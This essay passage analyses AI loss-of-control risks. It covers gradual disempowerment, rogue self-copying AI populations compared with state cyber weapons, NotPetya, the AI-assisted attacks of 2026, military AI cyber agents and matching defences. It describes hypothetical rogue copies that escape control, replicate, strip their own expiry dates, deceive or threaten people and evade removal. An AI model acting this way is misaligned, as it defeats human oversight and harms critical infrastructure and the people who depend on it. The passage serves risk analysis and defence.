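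All these figures also assume that an AI population is already disrupting institutions. If the chance of that were one in ten, the 27% would become 2.7%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, so the calculations are more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating the risk.

### Disempowerment without any rogue copies

People might also lose control even if every AI system does what its owner wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. If AI replaces people in nearly every role, that reason disappears.

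In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies therefore need people to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the offices, and a soldier or official can refuse an order. Governments that live on oil money instead of taxes often listen less to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to live on taxes from AI companies. Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that destroyed its followers would usually die out with them, but an ideology that AI systems spread might survive.

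Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Suppose people spend 70 units in an economy of 100. If their spending doubles to 140 while the economy grows to 2,000, they are twice as rich, but their share of the economy falls from 70% to 7%. This is relative disempowerment, and it could feel like prosperity. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford basic necessities.

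Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might struggle to use one institution to correct another. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their work. Companies could also spend their growing profits on changing laws and public opinion.

This route needs hardly any of the seven conditions. There is no secret population. Companies and governments want the systems to keep running, so nobody orders a shutdown, and people maintain the hardware willingly. Neither better defences against escaped copies nor aligning each AI system with its owner's wishes would help stop it. It does need AI to become better or cheaper than people at almost everything, and it needs people to keep handing over decisions even when they can see where this is leading. *Dimensional Characterization and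 Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as an unintentional risk that arises from many systems together, with no single defining event.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues from sociology that such accounts leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so society moves towards disaster without serious opposition. But people who expect to lose their work or their vote tend to organise. Jedlička argues that the most serious upheavals may come from how people react to the expectation of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself.

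This is a strong objection to any claim that the decline would be smooth. It is weaker against the later stages, because strikes work only while employers need workers, and protests work best while the police might refuse to break them up. Resistance would probably have to come early, when the losses were still small and many people were benefiting. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

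The gradual process could also make a rogue population more dangerous. An intruder in a water utility's systems has more power over the city if the utility has dismissed the workers who could run its pumps by hand. If robots maintain the power stations, rogue copies no longer need to pay, deceive or threaten the people who used to do it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. If a rogue population appeared late in that process, people might already have handed over most of what it needed.

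## How this differs from a state using AI as a weapon

A rogue AI population has no government behind it. Governments already use AI to attack, coerce and control people, whereas a full escape has not happened. The two dangers can involve the same models and victims, but they differ in who is in charge and what might stop them.

| | State misuse | Rogue proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the aim | Officials | The person who released the copies, the copies themselves, or nobody |
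| Who can call it off | The government, if it still controls the weapon | Possibly nobody |
| Threats and bargaining | Can work, because officials have a lot to lose | Work only if the copies want something and can keep agreements |
| Resources | Taxes, spies and data centres | Stolen or rented compute |
| End state | Some people hold power over others | A lasting nuisance or, at worst, disempowerment |
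| Responsibility in law | The state | Unsettled |

A state's hackers have a great advantage over rogue copies because their own country's police protect them. But a state also has territory, trade and people, so other states can threaten it.

When a state uses AI as a weapon, people remain in power, though that may not help those they rule. *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026) reports that state-run surveillance operations around the world have used Anthropic's model. A government that watched its citizens closely enough might become almost impossible to remove. But its leaders would still die eventually, and they could lose a war or fall out with each other.

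International law holds a state responsible for what its army and intelligence agencies do, and for what private groups do on its instructions or under its control. Software is not a legal person, so after a rogue AI outbreak a court would have to look for a developer, owner or user at fault. A government might also be at fault for doing nothing, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to harm done over the internet.

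### NotPetya

The NotPetya worm of 2017 shows that a state can choose a weapon's target and still be unable to call it off. On 27 June, attackers sent the worm out through an update to an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. Multinationals with Ukrainian offices used the program too, and the worm spread from those offices through their networks. It hit the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck, the delivery company FedEx and even Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

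The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion. Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, FedEx put its losses at about $400 million, and Maersk expected to lose up to $300 million. These three companies, none of them Ukrainian, account for about a fifth of the total.

At first NotPetya looked like criminal extortion because it showed victims a note demanding $300 in Bitcoin, but it had no working way to restore their files. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia denies responsibility.

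Even then, the legal consequences were unclear. Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, but New Jersey courts ruled that the exclusion did not cover this attack.

NotPetya did most of its damage within hours and couldn't adapt. Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in roughly ten days, without having to fend off repeated new break-ins. A similar weapon with an AI agent inside it might have kept finding new ways in during the rebuild.

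### The attacks of 2026 had people behind them

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using agent software designed for testing defences. These agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the NCSC found them exploiting no new kinds of weakness, and said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might not be.

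On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* that largely automated campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current official term for AI, so the title doesn't mean the attackers had superhuman systems. Much of the warning is about ARTEX, a free attack tool released in July.

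The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that people still chose the targets and oversaw the attacks in the campaigns documented so far. One group, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state, tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several cases it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Another group, based in China, targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them.

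Google and Anthropic had described similar activity in September. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports Google's finding that criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly use AI to automate and scale up their attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) describes another, linked to Iran, that used Claude to help target American naval forces.

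Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases and that they aren't typical, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They do suggest that people are doing less of the work themselves. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that, according to the company, humans often oversaw the work rather than carrying it out. People who do less leave fewer traces for investigators to find.

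### What a victim can tell on the first day

A hospital whose computers are failing may not know whether the cause is a government, a criminal gang, a rogue AI or just a technical fault. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that widespread American outages in the autumn affected Microsoft and several federal agencies, and that officials blamed most of them on technical problems.

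The FBI lists typical signs of an AI attacker, such as very fast decisions and quick changes to failed requests. A rogue agent would show the same signs. The tools don't identify the attacker either, because criminals and state-backed groups both use ARTEX. Skill used to be a better clue, but Otto reports that AI has removed the advantage that set state hackers apart. In one criminal case, agents compromised thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).

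An absence of visible human operators is also weak evidence of a rogue AI. Suppose that 95% of AI attacks have people directing them and 5% don't. If investigators would find no sign of an operator in half of the directed attacks and in all of the others, then the chance that an attack with no visible operator is really undirected is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 9.5%

So the finding only raises the chance from 5% to 9.5%. The 5% is made up, and it would have to be much higher once people knew a rogue population existed. But for now, investigators should usually start by looking for a person.

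The attacker's aims may be a better guide. The NCSC's annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. An attack that steals a foreign ministry's negotiating papers just before a summit probably has a government behind it. One aimed mostly at finding processors might come from a rogue AI population or from a gang that resells computing power.

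Someone may be able to stop an attack even if nobody ordered it, as OpenAI could at Hugging Face. The victim's most useful step is then to find out who is running the model and call them.

### What a wrong guess would cost

Retaliating against a state for a rogue AI's attack would punish a government that could not have stopped it. That government might retaliate in turn, and the victim would lose the government's help in shutting down copies of the AI in its territory. Participants in RAND's exercise faced this problem with China.

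Blaming a rogue AI for a state's attack causes different problems. The victim might share details of its defences with the attacker because it believed they were fighting the outbreak together. The attacker would also learn that it could avoid punishment this way.

Negotiation can fail too. NotPetya's victims had nobody to negotiate with who could restore their files. A rogue AI population could be more misleading, because one copy might answer messages, accept money and promise to stop without controlling the other copies. A victim could test such a promise by asking for a short pause at a set time across several networks. If the attacks stopped as agreed, that would show that somebody or something could direct them, but not whether it was a government.

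Some actions, such as isolating infected machines and protecting backups, make sense before anyone knows who is responsible. Retaliation can usually wait. Governments took eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, and charges and sanctions still followed.

### Weapons that could escape their owners

A state's AI weapon could become a rogue population. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, define a military AI cyber agent as a fully autonomous agent that plans and carries out cyber operations. They know of no public evidence that any state has deployed one. But they argue that AI tools can already do almost every stage of an attack with little or no help, and that the main thing missing is a reliable system to direct the whole operation.

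Dubber and Lazar expect states to build such agents for two reasons. A state could use them to coerce another country by threatening its electricity, fuel or water. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut it off from the internet. This might appeal to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar also think competition would push states to field these agents before testing them properly.

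A military robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar compare its escape to an industrial accident. A cyber agent that can copy itself has no such limit. It might discover that copying itself is useful, or its makers might build in the ability. Defenders would then have to find every copy, because any they missed could replace the ones they removed.

The case for rogue proliferation needs a reason why an escaped AI would attack a power grid. This argument supplies one, because a state would have built the AI to do so. The state would also have given it tested tools and perhaps access to the grid already.

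Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too fragile. They reply that software can interpret computer networks much more easily than a battlefield, and that WannaCry and NotPetya together did more than $14 billion in damage without being able to adapt. The second is that defenders would notice such large models moving around. They reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected in time. The third is that a ban would work. They doubt this because cyber weapons are cheap and deniable, and a state can't show inspectors the software flaws it relies on without making those flaws useless.

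Their argument is weakest on hardware. They suggest an agent could split its model among machines in different regions, and they call the resulting delays engineering hurdles that states might overcome within a few years. But a frontier model split between cities would react too slowly to fight defenders well, so small models that each fit on one machine seem more likely to survive.

The dead hand also deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it works, but a state that proves it can break into a power grid shows the grid's owners what to repair. A government also has good reasons to want an off switch, since its own companies use the same internet and can be damaged too, as Rosneft was by NotPetya.

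Dubber and Lazar recommend three kinds of remedy:

- **Keeping the weapons from spreading.** States should protect them from leaks and never give them to proxy groups, and researchers should think carefully before publishing models that can carry out whole attacks.
- **Better defences.** Defenders should develop systems that spot unusual behaviour, decoys that lure copies into isolated machines, and ways to disable an agent once they have found it.
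- **Tougher infrastructure.** Operators should divide up their networks and keep manual controls and paper records, so that essential services can continue without computers they trust.

Leaks are a real danger. WannaCry and NotPetya both used an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost.

### A weapon that outlives its orders

Copies of a software weapon can keep running after a war ends, and the developer may have little control over them once the software is public. For example, ARTEX's developer withdrew it on 8 October, but The Hacker News reports that researchers had counted 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels by 24 November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. People copied ARTEX, some of them for legitimate testing, but an AI agent that could copy itself might spread without their help.

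Naval mines raised a similar problem, and a 1907 treaty requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. States could build an expiry date into cyber weapons too. Stuxnet, a worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges and then spread far beyond them, but it contained a date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading.

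An expiry date is less reliable in an agent that can rewrite its own code, because a single copy that lost the date could spread again after the others expired. A safer design would make each copy depend on a model in the state's data centre, so that the state could cut them all off. But this would also give the enemy a target, and it wouldn't suit a dead hand system, which has to work after the state's data centres are gone.

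The state that released a weapon would know best how to remove it. It might keep quiet anyway, because helping would mean admitting responsibility and revealing its methods.

### A state that shelters rogue copies

A government might find rogue copies in its data centres and decide to keep them, perhaps because they were attacking its enemies. The copies would gain hardware and protection, which a rogue population most lacks. But other countries would then have a government to threaten or bargain with, and would know where some of the copies were.

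A government that knowingly used rogue copies of an AI could become legally responsible for their actions. A fairly good precedent is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by Iranian students in 1979. The International Court of Justice found that the Iranian government was not directly responsible for the original attack, but that the occupation became the state's own act once its leaders endorsed it and kept it going.

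Sheltering the copies could also harm the host state. Its officials might believe they controlled the copies when the copies were cooperating only while it served their own goals. Other states could then be negotiating with a government that couldn't keep its promises.

### A government that blames a rogue AI

A government could disguise its own attack as the work of a rogue AI, much as NotPetya's ransom note disguised a state attack as a crime. This excuse has become more believable since the summer of 2026. Air and colleagues note that state-aligned groups have reasons to deploy self-copying agents deliberately, including spying and keeping their access to hacked systems.

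Other governments could ask the suspected state to prove its innocence by sharing its records, letting foreign investigators examine the machines and helping to shut down the copies of the AI. A guilty government could fake some of this cooperation, and an innocent one might refuse in order to protect its secrets. Still, a state that blames a rogue AI and then obstructs every effort to remove it deserves suspicion.

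States could also agree that anyone who releases an autonomous weapon is responsible for everything it does, even after losing control of it. Loss of control would then be a much weaker excuse when investigators could trace the weapon to its maker, and governments would have a stronger reason to build weapons they can stop.

### Which defences work against which danger

Most technical defences work against both a rogue AI and a state using AI as a weapon. These include patching, dividing up networks, keeping backups offline and being able to run pumps by hand. The FBI also advises organisations to automate the first steps of containment, such as revoking stolen passwords and isolating affected machines, because people are too slow to keep up. Staff can review the decisions afterwards, but a false alarm could disconnect a hospital system that was working properly.

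Deterrence works mainly against states, because sanctions, criminal charges and the threat of retaliation depend on the target having something to lose. They could still help indirectly against a rogue AI population by discouraging governments from releasing or sheltering it.

Training AI systems to respect limits helps mainly against agents that overstep without orders, because a state can remove that training from an open-weight model or train its own model. Checks by companies that rent out processors are also more useful against rogue copies than against a large state, which has its own data centres. Protecting a developer's weights helps against both, since a state could also steal them.

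Removing every copy of the AI would end a rogue outbreak, unless someone released the model again, but a state could launch another attack the next day. However, a state can agree to stop while its agents are still in the victim's network, whereas a rogue population may have nobody who can make such an agreement.

International cooperation is easier to justify against rogue AIs than against a state using AI as a weapon, because almost every government would want the rogue AIs gone. A direct line between national cyber agencies would help with both dangers. One government could quickly ask another whether an attack was deliberate, then compare the answer with what happened next.
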